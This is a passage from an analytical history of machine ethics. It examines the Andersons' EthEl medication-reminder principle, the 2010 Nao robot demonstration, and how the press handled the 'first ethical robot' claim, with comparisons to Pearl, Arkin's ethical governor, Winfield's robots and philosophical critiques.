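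The patient gets three hours without interference, then a reminder, then another three hours to take the tablet. At 14:00 a second reminder and a notification become preferable at the same time, and EthEl notifies the overseer. The doctor then has six hours before the severe harm would occur at 20:00.

The differentials at 11:00 match those of the cancer patient in denial from the training set, and the clause that makes EthEl speak up about a heart tablet is the one MedEthEx learned from his case. If EthEl had stayed silent until 17:00, the level would have reached 2 and the differentials would have matched those of the man who refuses an antibiotic out of irrational fear.

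Suppose a second patient has a once-a-day tablet due at 08:00. Missing it would do only some harm and lose only some benefit, both after 24 hours. Both maximums are 1, so the levels rise by one twenty-fourth of a point per hour. They reach 0.5 at 20:00, when EthEl gives a reminder. If the patient disregards it, notifying the overseer would not become preferable until 08:00 the next day, when the harm has already occurred and the next tablet is due.

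In this illustration, a medication that prevents harm follows a general pattern:

- first reminder after T / 2M hours;
- notification after T / M hours.

EthEl thus waits half as long when the patient faces severe harm rather than some harm, or when the harm comes twice as fast. The Andersons wanted this kind of behavior in 2007, when they described reminders and notifications in proportion to what the patient stood to lose.

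A third patient has a mild painkiller that brings some relief, and skipping it does no harm. The difference on beneficence can never exceed 2, and the test requires 3, so EthEl never reminds this patient. This result comes from the training case of the man with the virus, whose doctor should accept his refusal of symptom relief. That answer was reasonable for a doctor whose patient had refused the medication, but it is less suitable for a patient who has said nothing and might welcome a reminder.

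The imagined robot in *Robot Be Good*, by contrast, brings a resident his medication as soon as it is due at 10 a.m., because doing good then takes priority over its other tasks. Anderson and Anderson said that this robot, with its wider range of tasks, would need a more complicated principle than the reminder program had.

The choice of rounding function also affects whether the program helps the patient. If it rounded down instead of to the nearest whole number, the ethical principle would be the same, but the heart patient would get the first reminder at 14:00, and the overseer would get the message at 20:00, when the severe harm was already due.

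The linear version also doesn't fit everything the Andersons described. Their robot was supposed to notify the overseer about the loss of considerable benefit. But when a patient would lose a significant benefit by missing a medication, without being harmed, the first reminder comes after three quarters of the available time, and the benefit is gone before the second clock can justify a notification. For such medications, the robot's levels for notifying would have to rise faster than in the linear version, or start higher.

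### From adviser to agent

EthEl took its rule from MedEthEx. A health worker consulted MedEthEx once about a refusal that had already happened and received one answer. EthEl applies the rule repeatedly to the same missed dose, and the right answer can change while the patient does nothing. One dilemma can therefore move through different cases among the 18 that MedEthEx treated as separate dilemmas. In the heart example, the dilemma begins as a case with no harm or benefit at stake, where the worker should accept the refusal. Three hours later, it has become a case with some of each, where the worker should try again.

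Anderson and Anderson made this change without retraining the program. The program learned its rule when they designed the software, and EthEl does not revise that rule in use. If a patient sensibly declines the same tablet every day for a month, EthEl will still treat them as it did on the first day, unless the overseer changes the inputs.

A second change is that nobody describes the particular refusal to EthEl. MedEthEx relied on a health worker to judge whether the patient's decision was fully autonomous. EthEl calculates the levels from the clock and the doctor's earlier description of the medication. This saves work and allows EthEl to act at any hour. But if today's refusal was unusual, perhaps because the patient was confused or had just been sick, EthEl would proceed as it did the day before, while a health worker could notice and give MedEthEx different answers.

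EthEl also acts on its decisions by reminding the patient directly, whereas MedEthEx only gave advice, which a doctor could ignore if it seemed odd. A mistaken reminder is easy to notice and usually does little damage, but a mistaken decision to stay silent is harder to catch because the overseer has no message to question and may assume that the patient is taking the medication.

In their 2015 chapter, Anderson and Anderson describe an ethical robot assistant whose central feature is a principle that selects the best action at each moment, rather than only checking whether a proposed action is acceptable. EthEl had already worked this way on a small scale, comparing two actions at a time, one of which was doing nothing. It therefore needed an ethical reason to interrupt the patient and did not simply follow a timetable.

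EthEl cannot make the patient take the tablet. Its most drastic action is to notify the overseer, who then decides what to do next. The overseer can ask the patient why she is refusing, and so learn whether her decision is fully autonomous.

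## The Nao demonstration of 2010

The EthEl program of 2008 could determine that a reminder was due, but it needed a robot to find the patient and bring the tablet. In 2010, the Andersons installed the principle on Nao. That October, the Moral Machines blog congratulated them and described Nao as "the first robotic implementation" of their work on EthEl.

### The robot

Nao walks on two legs and has cameras, microphones and a synthetic voice. The Andersons' robot was blue and white and just under two feet tall, according to a 2018 story in the Great Bend Tribune, a Kansas newspaper. AZoRobotics, a robotics news site, reported that Nao could walk on tabletops and grasp objects such as pill bottles. To take a tablet from a robot that size on the floor, a patient would have to sit or bend down.

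In 2018, the Great Bend Tribune gave Nao's price as about $9,000. Markoff (2013), in *Robots like us*, had called it a $16,000 robot and mentioned its use in research laboratories and robot soccer leagues. Neither price is from 2010, but Markoff's is closer to that year and probably the better guide.

Nao also had social behaviors unrelated to medication. Markoff described an engineer at Aldebaran's Paris offices who kissed a Nao on the cheek. The robot tilted its head, touched his cheek and made a smacking sound. When Michael Anderson took his own Nao out of its shipping box, it looked around and said "I think I'm going to like it here", according to the Great Bend Tribune. The remark, presumably preinstalled, was a milder case of the pretended affection Anderson had criticized in another reminder robot in 2008.

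### A run, from the doctor's input to the e-mail

Anderson and Anderson credited Nao with four abilities. It could find a patient who needed a reminder and walk toward them, bring the medication, talk in natural language, and e-mail the overseer. Together with their account of the program, this gives the following sequence for a patient who keeps refusing an important medication:

1. The overseer enters the time of the dose and the four facts about its possible harm and benefit.
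2. Nao waits while the program updates the duty levels.
3. When the principle favors a reminder, Nao finds the patient, brings the medication and says that it is time to take it.
4. The patient refuses, and Nao leaves them alone for the time being.
5. Nao reminds the patient again when the principle favors another reminder.
6. If the patient still refuses and could now suffer harm or lose considerable benefit, Nao e-mails the overseer.

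The fifth step is harder to derive from the rule than it looks, because in the linear calculation for the heart medication, a second reminder and a notification became preferable at the same moment. That left no time for another reminder before the notification. Anderson and Anderson described a robot that chooses whether to keep reminding the patient, so Nao's program probably spaced the two actions differently.

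A run with a less important medication ends earlier. AZoRobotics reports that Nao backs off if the patient refuses a painkiller, but may insist or report the refusal if the patient cannot do without the drug. "Insist" can only mean reminding the patient again, since the robot could not force anyone to take a drug. The painkiller example does not quite fit the learned rule. A refusal implies that Nao has already offered the pills, but under the rule a mild painkiller never justifies even a first reminder. Either Nao's program set a lower threshold for a first reminder than the rule does, or the news account simplified what the robot did.

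The overseer can also fit a whole run into a short demonstration by entering times in minutes instead of hours. Under the same linear calculation, if severe harm would occur after four minutes, the first reminder comes after one minute and the e-mail after two. Anderson and Anderson did not report the times they used.

They also gave no examples of the conversation. To give a reminder, the robot needs only to say a sentence or two and tell a yes from a no, which is much less than "natural language" might suggest. Nothing else the patient said would have affected the decision, because the program calculated the duty levels from the overseer's input. If a patient had told Nao that yesterday's tablet made her dizzy, for example, the timing of the next reminder would not have changed.

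It is also unclear how Nao could tell whether the patient had taken the tablet, though it is supposed to e-mail the doctor if the patient does not comply. If Nao accepted a spoken answer, a patient could say yes without taking the tablet, and the doctor would not be told. A check would catch this but would intrude more on the patient, and Michael Anderson had objected in 2008 when a robot asked a woman to show it her empty pill box.

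### The imagined EthEl and her typical day

After describing Nao, Anderson and Anderson turned to a "full-fledged version" of an eldercare robot, which they called EthEl in the article. They used "she" for this imagined robot and "it" for Nao, which helps readers tell them apart.

The imagined EthEl works in an assisted-living facility. Early in the morning she stands in a corner, plugged into a wall socket. Once her batteries are full, her duty to do good overrides her duty to maintain herself, and she goes around the room offering to bring residents a drink or take a message to someone. When a resident in distress asks for a nurse, EthEl interrupts her rounds to fetch one, because ignoring the resident would violate her duty to prevent harm. She then resumes her rounds. At 10 a.m. she finds a resident whose medication is due and gives it to him. Later, when everyone is watching television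 and her batteries are low, she returns to her corner to recharge.

Anderson and Anderson said that this robot would need a more complicated principle but the same general approach. The imagined EthEl has to choose among many tasks, and its duties include one to itself, which the learned 2008 rule does not cover. With that rule alone, it would have no ethical reason to stop for a recharge.

Nobody refuses anything during the typical day. The resident whose medication is due at 10 a.m. apparently just takes it, and respect for autonomy never comes up. The story covers far more tasks than the Nao demonstration but leaves out the dilemma the real robot could handle.

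| | EthEl program, 2008 | Nao demonstration, 2010 | Imagined EthEl in the 2010 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Prototype software | The reminder program on a real robot | A robot in a story |
| Tasks | Decide when to remind and when to notify | Find the patient, bring the medication, remind, e-mail the overseer | Recharge, make rounds, run errands, fetch a nurse, give out medication |
| Duties involved | Autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence | The same three | Beneficence, nonmaleficence and a duty to maintain itself |
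| Principle | The rule MedEthEx learned | The same rule | A more complicated one, still to be developed |

In the print edition of Anderson and Anderson's article, a box headed "The first ethical robot" correctly describes Nao's task as deciding whether and how often to remind a patient. The drawing in the same box shows an imagined robot choosing among several requests, including one for food and one for the television remote, and delivering medicine first. The text beside the drawing describes what such a robot "could" do, but a reader who only glanced at the page might think Nao had done it.

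The opening scene about the remote is also imaginary, as Anderson and Anderson said. In it, the robot explains to the disappointed resident why its decision was fair. They did not list such explanations among Nao's abilities, although they said that another benefit of giving a robot principles is that it can justify its behavior. Nao's program had a principle from which it could have built an explanation. It might have told a patient that it was calling the doctor because the missed dose could now do harm, but there is no report that it did.

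### Who programmed Nao

Anderson and Anderson wrote that they "then programmed the principle into a humanoid robot". UConn Today and AZoRobotics also credited the couple. The work probably dates from 2010 or shortly before. EthEl was still a prototype program in November 2008, the Moral Machines blog called the robot work recent in October 2010, and a timeline in the print edition of the Scientific American article dated it to 2010.

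*Building an Ethical Robot* (Sharkles, 2010), a blog post based on a Boston Globe story, reported that the Andersons had teamed up with some of their students on three projects with Nao, and that the medication reminders were the main one. AZoRobotics described a second project, in which Nao was to recognize sounds such as a patient crying out for help. It also described a University of Connecticut study of whether the robot could help children with autism.

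The only student AZoRobotics named was Timothy Becker, who talked about the sounds. dblp's *Human-Robot Interaction in Elder Care* (2011), a list of papers from a workshop in San Francisco that August, includes a related paper by Becker on a general perceptual model for eldercare robots. Students may also have helped to program the reminders, but neither account credits them with that.

The Great Bend Tribune gave a different account in 2018. It reported that the Andersons wrote the program with three duties and then partnered with Vincent Berenz, a roboticist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, who "embedded the program into NAO". According to the newspaper, this happened before the Andersons expanded the robot's duties from three to seven, which would make Berenz the programmer of the 2010 demonstration.

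The newspaper may have merged two periods of work. The 2010 accounts credit only the Andersons with programming the reminders and do not mention Berenz, whose documented work with them is from years later. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) presented the later system with seven duties, and *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) covered a simulated and a real robot. A journalist who interviewed the couple in 2018 could easily have heard about both robots as one continuous project. But Berenz may also have made an early contribution that the 2010 accounts left out, and the published record does not settle the question.

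### A demonstration and a video

The Andersons reported the demonstration in a six-page article in a magazine for general readers. Most of the article is about machine ethics in general, and only one paragraph describes what Nao could do. They called the robot "a first demonstration" and their results preliminary. On November 8, 2010, UConn Today published its own story with a YouTube video. The video had more than 10,000 views by the time the site added a note about later coverage.

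These accounts do not give the number of runs, or how often Nao failed to find the patient or misunderstood an answer. The Andersons presented another paper on prima facie duties and elder care at the 2011 workshop. There is no known trial of the Nao reminder with patients from this period, and no known success rate or comparison with another reminder system.

A video is reasonable evidence that a robot can walk up to someone and deliver a reminder, but much weaker evidence of what made it do so. In the heart medication example, the principle produces a reminder at 11:00 and a notification at 14:00, and a timer set to those two times would look the same on film. A better demonstration would change only the doctor's input, for instance from severe harm to some harm, and show the robot waiting longer as a result. Publishing the duty levels next to the robot's actions would also let viewers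 check each decision against the principle.

A comparison could also have shown what the body contributed. Below Sharkles' post, a reader who liked the idea of medication reminders asked whether the task needed "a full scale robot". The decision does not need one, since the same program could run on a bedside computer and send the same e-mail. But Nao could look for a patient who had left the room and bring the tablet, which might help someone who forgets or has trouble walking. Its body might also make a reminder feel more intrusive. Only people who used both versions could say which effect was stronger.

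At about this time, Tiwari, Warren and colleagues (2011) also tested a medication robot with older people. In *Feasibility Study of a Robotic Medication Assistant for the Elderly*, 10 fairly independent residents of an aged-care facility took their medications while a robot ran a reminder program, then filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview. All of them completed the session, and most found the robot easy to use, but the trial also uncovered a number of technical errors. The study was small and examined whether people could use the robot and liked it, so it provides little evidence about what a robot should do when someone refuses. A similar session with Nao could still have shown whether patients found its reminders too frequent and whether it reliably recognized when they said no.

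## The claim to be the first ethical robot, and how the press reported it

In the body of *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson wrote that their robot was "to our knowledge" the first to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions. In the sentence before, they wrote that the robot could so far choose among "only a few possible options", such as whether to keep reminding a patient, and when, or to accept the patient's decision.

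The print edition repeated the claim in four other places, each time without "to our knowledge":

| Place in the magazine | Wording | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Body text | "to our knowledge, it is the first robot to rely on an ethical principle" | The principle determines what the robot does, and the authors know of no earlier case |
| Summary box | "for the first time programmed a robot to act based on an ethical principle" | The same, with no hedge |
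| Photo caption | "the first robot to have been programmed with an ethical principle" | The principle is somewhere in the program |
| Timeline | "first robot whose behavior is guided by an ethical principle" | The principle affects what the robot does |
| Sidebar heading | "the first ethical robot" | The robot itself is ethical |

The heading makes the largest claim. A robot can follow an ethical principle in one small task without being ethical in general.

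The timeline starts with a humanoid robot that Leonardo da Vinci designed in 1495 and continues through Bentham, Asimov's laws, Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence and the computer HAL 9000. The last two entries are the Andersons' own work: a 2004 paper that proposed programming ethical principles into robots, and Nao in 2010.

The summary box refers to "the authors" in the third person, so the magazine's editors probably wrote it, and perhaps the captions too. The website version has the hedged sentence and the limit but none of these additions, so online readers got a more careful claim than print readers.

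### The university's version

Susan Anderson's university broadened the claim in November 2010, when UConn Today announced that the couple had accomplished "something that's never been done before: They've programmed a robot to behave ethically." The announcement left out "to our knowledge" and the remark about the few options. It also changed the claim from relying on a principle to behaving ethically, which is a claim about results, and the Andersons had no results from patients.

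The rest of the story was more restrained. It described the task accurately and acknowledged that reminding people to take medicine "may seem relatively trivial". Michael Anderson told the university that the research was in its early stages. Careful readers could work out how little the robot did from these details, but the claim that it was a first was easier to repeat.

PhysOrg, a science news site, reprinted UConn Today's text the next day with that sentence unchanged. UConn Today later listed the Los Angeles Times, the Chicago Tribune, the Boston Globe and the Hartford Courant among the newspapers that had covered the work.

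### Trade sites and blogs in late 2010

Some trade coverage was more cautious than the university. AZoRobotics wrote of "attempts" at creating an ethical robot and said what would follow if they succeeded. It did not claim that Nao was the first, but it did say the robot could make an ethical choice.

McKnight's, a trade publication for long-term care, cited a CNN report and told aging baby boomers who dreaded nursing homes that they could "rest a little easier" because scientists had created a pill-dispensing robot. It called the machine a new home-care robot, which suggested that people might soon have one at home, but the Andersons had reported only a demonstration. It also gave insulin, in addition to painkillers, as an example of a drug whose refusal the robot could report.

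The friendliest coverage came from a machine ethics blog whose writers called the Andersons "our colleagues". They copied the magazine's description of what Nao could do almost word for word but made a narrower claim, presenting Nao only as the first robotic version of EthEl, so people who knew the earlier program could see that only the body was new.

Other bloggers had only the article as a source. *Ethical calculus* (2010) introduced "EthEl, an Ethical Eldercare robot of the Nao family" as "apparently the first machine ever programmed" with ethical principles. The word "apparently" keeps some of the Andersons' caution, but "machine" covers more than "robot", and the Andersons' own MedEthEx had applied a learned principle four years earlier. The blogger also treated the real Nao and the imagined EthEl as the same robot, and wrongly thought the Andersons had given it a principle of justice,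 probably because the sidebar's diagram includes fairness.

That post was skeptical as well as curious. Its writer pointed out that Aristotle thought the hard part of ethics was knowing how to apply principles, a skill people learn by imitating someone with practical wisdom. The writer supposed that EthEl and similar robots could keep learning and share what they learned, but Nao's rule was fixed.

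*Computing Virtue and Vice* (2010) described the robot's limits more accurately. The blogger was impressed that the Andersons had put an ethical code into a robot, but called the code "simplistic" and the task "relatively easy", and remarked that Asimov had thought about ethical robots more than fifty years before. The post predicted that robots needing more complicated ethics were at least a decade away. A commenter linked to a video and an article in AI Magazine. The blogger called the video "particularly impressive" and thanked the commenter as "Michael", so the commenter may have been Michael Anderson.

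The shortest and most hostile response came from a commenter on an engineers' forum where Sharkles had summarized the Boston Globe's story. On November 26, 2010, the commenter wrote: "The ultimate in nannyism - hope to never see it!" The commenter ignores the duty to respect autonomy, but takes the point of view of the person who would get the reminders.

### From 2015 to 2018

By 2015 the reminder robot had become a frequently cited experiment, and the discussion had moved on from whether it was the first ethical robot. Susan Anderson said that year that the robot's task sounds simple, but that even such a limited task raises nontrivial ethical questions.

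Journalists and researchers were now more interested in whether a robot should learn its ethics from examples or follow rules its designers wrote. Jerry Kaplan, who taught artificial intelligence and ethics at Stanford University, objected that nobody can know why a learning program produces a particular rule. His objection is a serious one for neural networks but hardly applies to MedEthEx, whose rule has four clauses, each traceable to one training case.

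Science News Explores' *Teaching robots right from wrong*, an article for students published in 2016 or later, presented the Andersons as one of three teams working on robot ethics and did not claim that they were first. It listed the robot's limited options: Nao might do nothing, remind the patient again later or alert a doctor. But it wrongly said the Andersons had published the results of their work with Nao in 2007. Their article that year outlined the EthEl program, and the robot came later. The error affects the claim to be first because it would put Nao two years ahead of its closest rival instead of a year behind.

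The strong claim returned in 2018. In *Personal robots are coming into your home*, Graham (2018) wrote that the couple had created "what they call the world's first ethical robot", and later in the article that Nao "had become the world's first ethical robot, the Andersons said". The Great Bend Tribune also ran her story, with the same wording.

Graham rightly attributed the claim to the Andersons both times but did not quote them directly, so it is unclear whether "the world's first ethical robot" was their phrase or her summary of an interview. The phrase left out "to our knowledge" and any mention of the few options, and added "world's". The story also said that Asimov's three laws had until recently been the only code of ethics for robots, which overlooked the military work of the previous decade.

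The same story did include a warning from Wendell Wallach, a technology ethicist at Yale and coauthor of *Moral Machines*. He told Graham that there was "too much hype" about what machines could do at the time. He was talking about robots in general, and Graham did not report asking him about Nao.

### Pearl, a robot that gave reminders before Nao

Whether any of these versions is true depends on what counts as a robot and what counts as relying on an ethical principle. If giving considerate medication reminders is enough, another robot qualified about nine years before Nao.

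*Pearl* (Pollack, Brown and colleagues) describes a mobile robot from a project that three American universities began in 1998. The robot reminded older people to eat, drink, take medicine and use the bathroom, and guided them around their building. The team included Pearl's reminder software in a field test at a retirement community in Oakmont, Pennsylvania, in June 2001. *Probabilistic control of human robot interaction* (Pineau, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2002) reports more than six deployments in an Oakmont care facility over two years. *Towards robotic assistants in nursing homes* (Pineau, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2003) reports that the robot gave reminders to elderly residents autonomously.

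Pearl's designers wanted "principled decisions" about when to issue a reminder. The software had to balance four objectives:

- the client knows what she is expected to do;
- she is more likely to do at least the required activities, such as taking medicine;
- the robot does not annoy her;
- she does not come to rely on it too much.

It began with a plan that scheduled every reminder for the earliest possible time, then improved the plan with rewriting rules. One rule deleted reminders for unimportant activities that the client seldom forgot. Another spread repeated reminders over the day, so that she would not get eight reminders in a row to drink water.

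Pollack and colleagues gave the example of a client who should use the toilet every three hours. If the robot sees her go into the bathroom at 10:40, it should cancel the reminder for 11:00 and set a later one. If that reminder would interrupt her favorite program, which runs from 1:30 to 2:00, the robot might speak at 1:25 and explain why.

Pearl's software was in some respects more considerate than EthEl, because it could take account of what the client had just done and what she liked, while EthEl worked from a clock and a doctor's estimates. Pearl also had a wider range of actions, 19 in all, including telling the client the weather and recharging its battery.

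Pearl had no rule about the client's right to refuse, however. Its software treated annoyance only as something to minimize, and its four objectives did not cover when to call a doctor. The team planned to let clients of later versions change some activities, such as social engagements, but not others, such as taking medicine. EthEl's designers treated that restriction as an ethical problem. In Moor's terms, Pearl was therefore at most an implicit ethical agent. It disproves the claim that Nao was the first robot to behave considerately, but not the claim that Nao was the first to follow an explicit ethical principle.

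### Arkin's ethical governor

The closest rival to EthEl came from military research. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) described software that checks an armed robot's decision to fire before the robot can carry it out. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, took the word "governor" from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

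The governor first turns information about the scene into logical statements, such as that the target is close to a cultural landmark. It then applies three tests:

1. Firing must not break any prohibition from the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement.
2. At least one rule must oblige the robot to fire.
3. The expected damage to civilians and buildings must be acceptable given the military importance of the target.

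If the action fails a test, the governor blocks it. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, in an area where it was allowed to attack. Its control program ordered an attack, but the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital and an apartment building, near a taxi. The governor searched for a spot where a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings, and found one where the bomb might still kill the people in the taxi.

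These rules are at least as explicit as the Andersons'. Each has a logical form for the program, a plain description for the operator, and a note of its legal origin. The work was also public. In May 2009, Georgia Tech's news item *Ethical Guide for Robot Warriors in the Works* reported that Arkin was in the first stages of developing the governor. The Scientific American article appeared 17 months later and does not mention him.

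Two facts still support the Andersons' claim. The drone existed only in a simulation, so no physical robot had acted on its rules. Those rules were also written by people, mostly from treaties and military orders, whereas a program learned the Andersons' rule from cases.

EthEl's principle selects the action itself, including the decision to do nothing, while the governor mainly vetoes or adjusts an attack that another part of the robot has proposed. This distinction is a better defense of the Andersons than the argument that the laws of war are law and not ethics. The third test weighs harm to civilians against a military purpose, which is as much an ethical judgment as weighing a missed dose against a patient's wishes.

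In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner wrote that the governor used a variant of "action-based machine ethics", citing a 2006 paper by the Andersons' group. They added that applying machine ethics to real-world robots was still at an early stage.

### Winfield's rescue robots

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, England, published his first experiments in 2014, too late to challenge the Andersons' claim to be first. His experiments are still a useful comparison because the robots responded to danger they had detected themselves. Winfield (2025) recalls using small e-puck robots first and Nao robots later. One robot was the ethical robot, others represented humans, and a marked danger zone represented a hole in the ground.

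The ethical robot predicted how each of several moves would turn out for itself and for the "human", which was played by another robot. It scored how unsafe each outcome was and chose the move with the lowest combined score. When it predicted that the other robot would enter the danger zone, it left its own path to intercept it. In the early trials, it succeeded every time it had one robot to save. When two were in danger at once, it often wavered between them, and it saved neither in almost half of the trials.

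Winfield could count successes and failures because anyone could see whether a robot had entered the zone. The Andersons had no such measure for whether Nao had called the doctor at the right time. But their rule balanced three duties, while Winfield's robot followed a rule like Asimov's first law and only had to prevent harm.

Winfield later surveyed the field with Michael and other colleagues in *Machine Ethics: The Design and Governance of Ethical AI and Autonomous Systems*. They knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, and Pearl was not among them. They listed the Andersons' demonstration first, but cited GenEth, the couple's later program for learning principles, rather than the 2010 Nao reminder. They described Arkin's governor as the earliest proposal of its kind and noted that nobody had tested it on real robots.

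The survey was not a neutral count, since it included Winfield's own robots, and Arkin and the Andersons were among his rivals for priority. But Winfield had no obvious reason to favor the Andersons, and the survey supports them on one point. Of the five demonstrations, only theirs used training, while the other four constrained the robot with rules set in advance.

### Which version of the claim holds up

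| System | Date | Physical robot | Explicit ethical rule | Rule learned from cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Field test in 2001 | Yes | No | No |
| MedEthEx | 2006 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Arkin's governor | 2009 | No, a simulated drone | Yes | No |
| Nao reminder | 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Winfield's rescue robot | 2014 | Yes | Arguably | No |

The claim that Nao was the first ethical robot is not justified. If "ethical" means treating people considerately, Pearl came first, and if it means having good judgment in general, Nao was not ethical. The university's claim that nobody had programmed a robot to behave ethically before is wrong for the same reason.

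The claim in the body of the article is more defensible. Nao may well have been the first robot to rely on an explicit ethical principle, provided that a simulated drone does not count as a robot. Excluding simulations is reasonable, because a physical robot has to find the patient and understand the answer, and a simulation can leave such problems out. But Nao's claim to have preceded Arkin's work then depends on its being a physical robot, since explicit rules had already governed a machine's choices in software.

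The claim to be first is safest if it specifies that the robot's ethical principle was learned. None of the other systems combined a physical robot with an ethical rule that a program had derived from cases. An unpublished or forgotten project could have done so earlier, so the claim should keep the words "to our knowledge", along with the Andersons' remark about the robot's few options.

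## How narrow the task was, and the objections to it

EthEl handled one type of dilemma, the missed or refused dose. It balanced three duties and could wait, remind the patient or notify the overseer. It dealt with one patient at a time, whom Anderson and Anderson assumed to be a competent adult. The doctor supplied the figures for harm and benefit, so the program never had to work out what a drug does or how ill the patient is.

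### What the doctor's figures leave to the program

Once the doctor has entered the figures, EthEl has little left to decide. If the doctor rates the harm a medication prevents as nil, some or severe and its benefit as nil, some or significant, there are nine possible combinations. EthEl never gives reminders for the two in which the medication prevents no harm and brings at most some benefit, and it eventually gives them for the other seven. Autonomy does not distinguish between the combinations, because the autonomy levels EthEl needs in order to give reminders are the same for every patient.

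This makes the doctor's rating the most important judgment in the process. For example, two doctors may disagree only about whether a bad night's sleep counts as harm. One may think that missing a hay fever tablet does no harm and only makes the patient less comfortable, in which case EthEl stays silent. The other may count the bad night as some harm, so EthEl reminds the patient and eventually reports a refusal by e-mail.

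A timer could do the same job. In the linear calculation used earlier for the heart medication, the first reminder comes after T / 2M hours if missing the dose does harm, or after ¾ of the time in which a significant benefit would be lost, whichever is sooner. Here M is the maximum harm and T is the number of hours until it occurs. A programmer could put this formula into a pill dispenser without mentioning duties, and the patient would get the first reminder at the same minute. The delay would have to vary by drug, since the formula gives three hours for the heart medication and twelve for the once-a-day tablet. If the levels rose differently over time, a different formula would give the reminder time.

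The principle is still useful even though a timer can imitate it. The fraction ¾ and the lack of any term for minor benefits both follow from the thresholds MedEthEx learned, so the Andersons' ethics would be built into the timer without being stated. In Moor's terms, the timer would be an implicit agent copying an explicit one. The explicit version is easier to correct. A hospital that wanted reminders for minor benefits could change one threshold from 3 to 2, and everyone could see what had changed. But EthEl only does arithmetic while it is running, and the moral judgments come from the ethicist who supplied the training verdicts and the doctor who rates the medication.

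In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, counted it as a strength that the Andersons and Winfield had made their methods work on actual robots, but found the examples "disappointingly limited in their scope". She also doubted that Winfield's robots and Arkin's governor were explicit ethical agents, because Winfield's robots handled one specific situation and could not justify their decisions, and the governor was confined to the battlefield. The Nao reminder's task was just as specific, and nobody reported that the robot explained itself to a patient, so it would probably fail her test too.

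### The Andersons' defense of narrow domains

Anderson and Anderson regarded the narrowness as a reason for confidence. People usually build machines for specific, limited domains, and deciding how a machine should behave in one domain is easier than finding rules for all of ethics. They thought most ethicists would agree on what is permissible if given a description of a particular situation, and they ruled out autonomous decisions by machines in cases where ethicists would not agree.

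Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) went further, suggesting that people find it easier to agree on how a machine should treat a person than on how people should treat each other. This is plausible up to a point for medication. Hardly anyone thinks a robot should force a tablet into a patient's mouth, but people do argue about when doctors may override a refusal.

However, the defense depends on how much of the situation is described. MedEthEx was trained on verdicts about patients whose reasons for refusing treatment were known: fear, religious belief, or false rumors. Ethicists could agree because they knew these reasons. EthEl's only input is that the patient has not taken the tablet, and agreement about fully described cases does not show what a machine should do without the patient's reasons.

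### Whether the reminder case needs several duties

Lucas and Comstock objected to the theory behind EthEl. In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* they proposed an imaginary rival, HedonMed, whose only duty is to "satisfice" expected welfare, or bring about a good enough outcome. Under this theory, autonomy matters only because feeling in control is part of a happy life. They wrote, "The duty to respect autonomy is satisfied whenever welfare is satisficed."

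HedonMed would need a lot of information about the patient. When it lacked information or time, it would fall back on rules of thumb, an idea Lucas and Comstock took from the philosopher R. M. Hare. These rules would resemble EthEl's duties, so the two machines would behave alike at first. Lucas and Comstock expected them to diverge as HedonMed learned more. In the abstract of the published chapter, they claim that their theory reaches the same verdict as the Andersons' in the eldercare case. If so, the case cannot show that a machine needs more than one duty.

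Their worked numbers describe EthEl, with no matching calculation for HedonMed, but it is easy to supply one. Suppose that interfering with the patient costs 1 unit of welfare, that each level of harm prevented is worth 1.2 units and that each level of benefit secured is worth 0.8. With h for the level of harm at stake and b for the level of benefit, a machine that simply adds up welfare should interfere when:

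1.2h + 0.8b > 1

Some benefit alone gives 0.8, so the machine stays silent. Some harm gives 1.2 and a significant benefit gives 1.6, so it interferes in both cases. The formula agrees with the learned rule for all nine combinations of harm and benefit. Lucas and Comstock are therefore right about EthEl, and its reminders provide no evidence for several duties over one.

This works only because EthEl gives every patient the same autonomy level. In *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (2012), Matthijs Pontier and Johan Hoorn of VU University Amsterdam tested a program with varying autonomy levels. It multiplies each duty by a weight (1 for autonomy, 0.74 for nonmaleficence and 0.52 for beneficence) and adds up the results. They tested it on cases the Andersons had used, including the man who refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of his religion. Trying again to persuade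 him scored 0.76 and accepting his refusal scored about −0.3, so the program would have kept arguing with him. To get the accepted answer, they added a rule that gives 2 extra points to any action that fully respects autonomy.

Their weights also give a different answer from the Andersons' when a refusal is not fully autonomous and would lead to some harm but no lost benefit. Accepting the refusal scores 0.13 and trying again scores −0.13, while MedEthEx recommends trying again. The Andersons' four training verdicts did not settle this case or one other, so two programs can match the same expert verdicts and still treat a patient differently.

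A utilitarian could defend the extra points by arguing that people suffer badly when others override their considered decisions. With enough extra points, adding up welfare could fit all 18 cases of refused treatment. But Lucas and Comstock did not want autonomy to be that secure. HedonMed would override it "on those rare occasions" when welfare required it. The two theories differ over the patient who is willing to die for his beliefs, and EthEl's reminders do not test that difference.

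Lucas and Comstock also wrote, incorrectly, that EthEl stops calculating when it reaches a conclusion that contradicts a prima facie duty. Every reminder contradicts such a duty by violating autonomy, yet EthEl still gives reminders. The two sides were closer on what to build at the time than their theories suggest. Lucas and Comstock accepted that a machine should start with decisions consistent with Ross's duties, because HedonMed required technology that did not yet exist.

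### Too simple a model of moral judgment

According to Pontier and Hoorn, Wendell Wallach, Stan Franklin and Colin Allen called the Andersons' model rudimentary and unable to accommodate the complexity of human decision making. They argued that people combine responses shaped by evolution and learning with reasoning from theory, and that morally intelligent robots will eventually need a similar combination.

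Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010) based their alternative on LIDA, a computer model of human cognition. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, they described how an agent's next action can arise from sensory data and the processes that interpret it, and how the model helps bring emotions into decision making.

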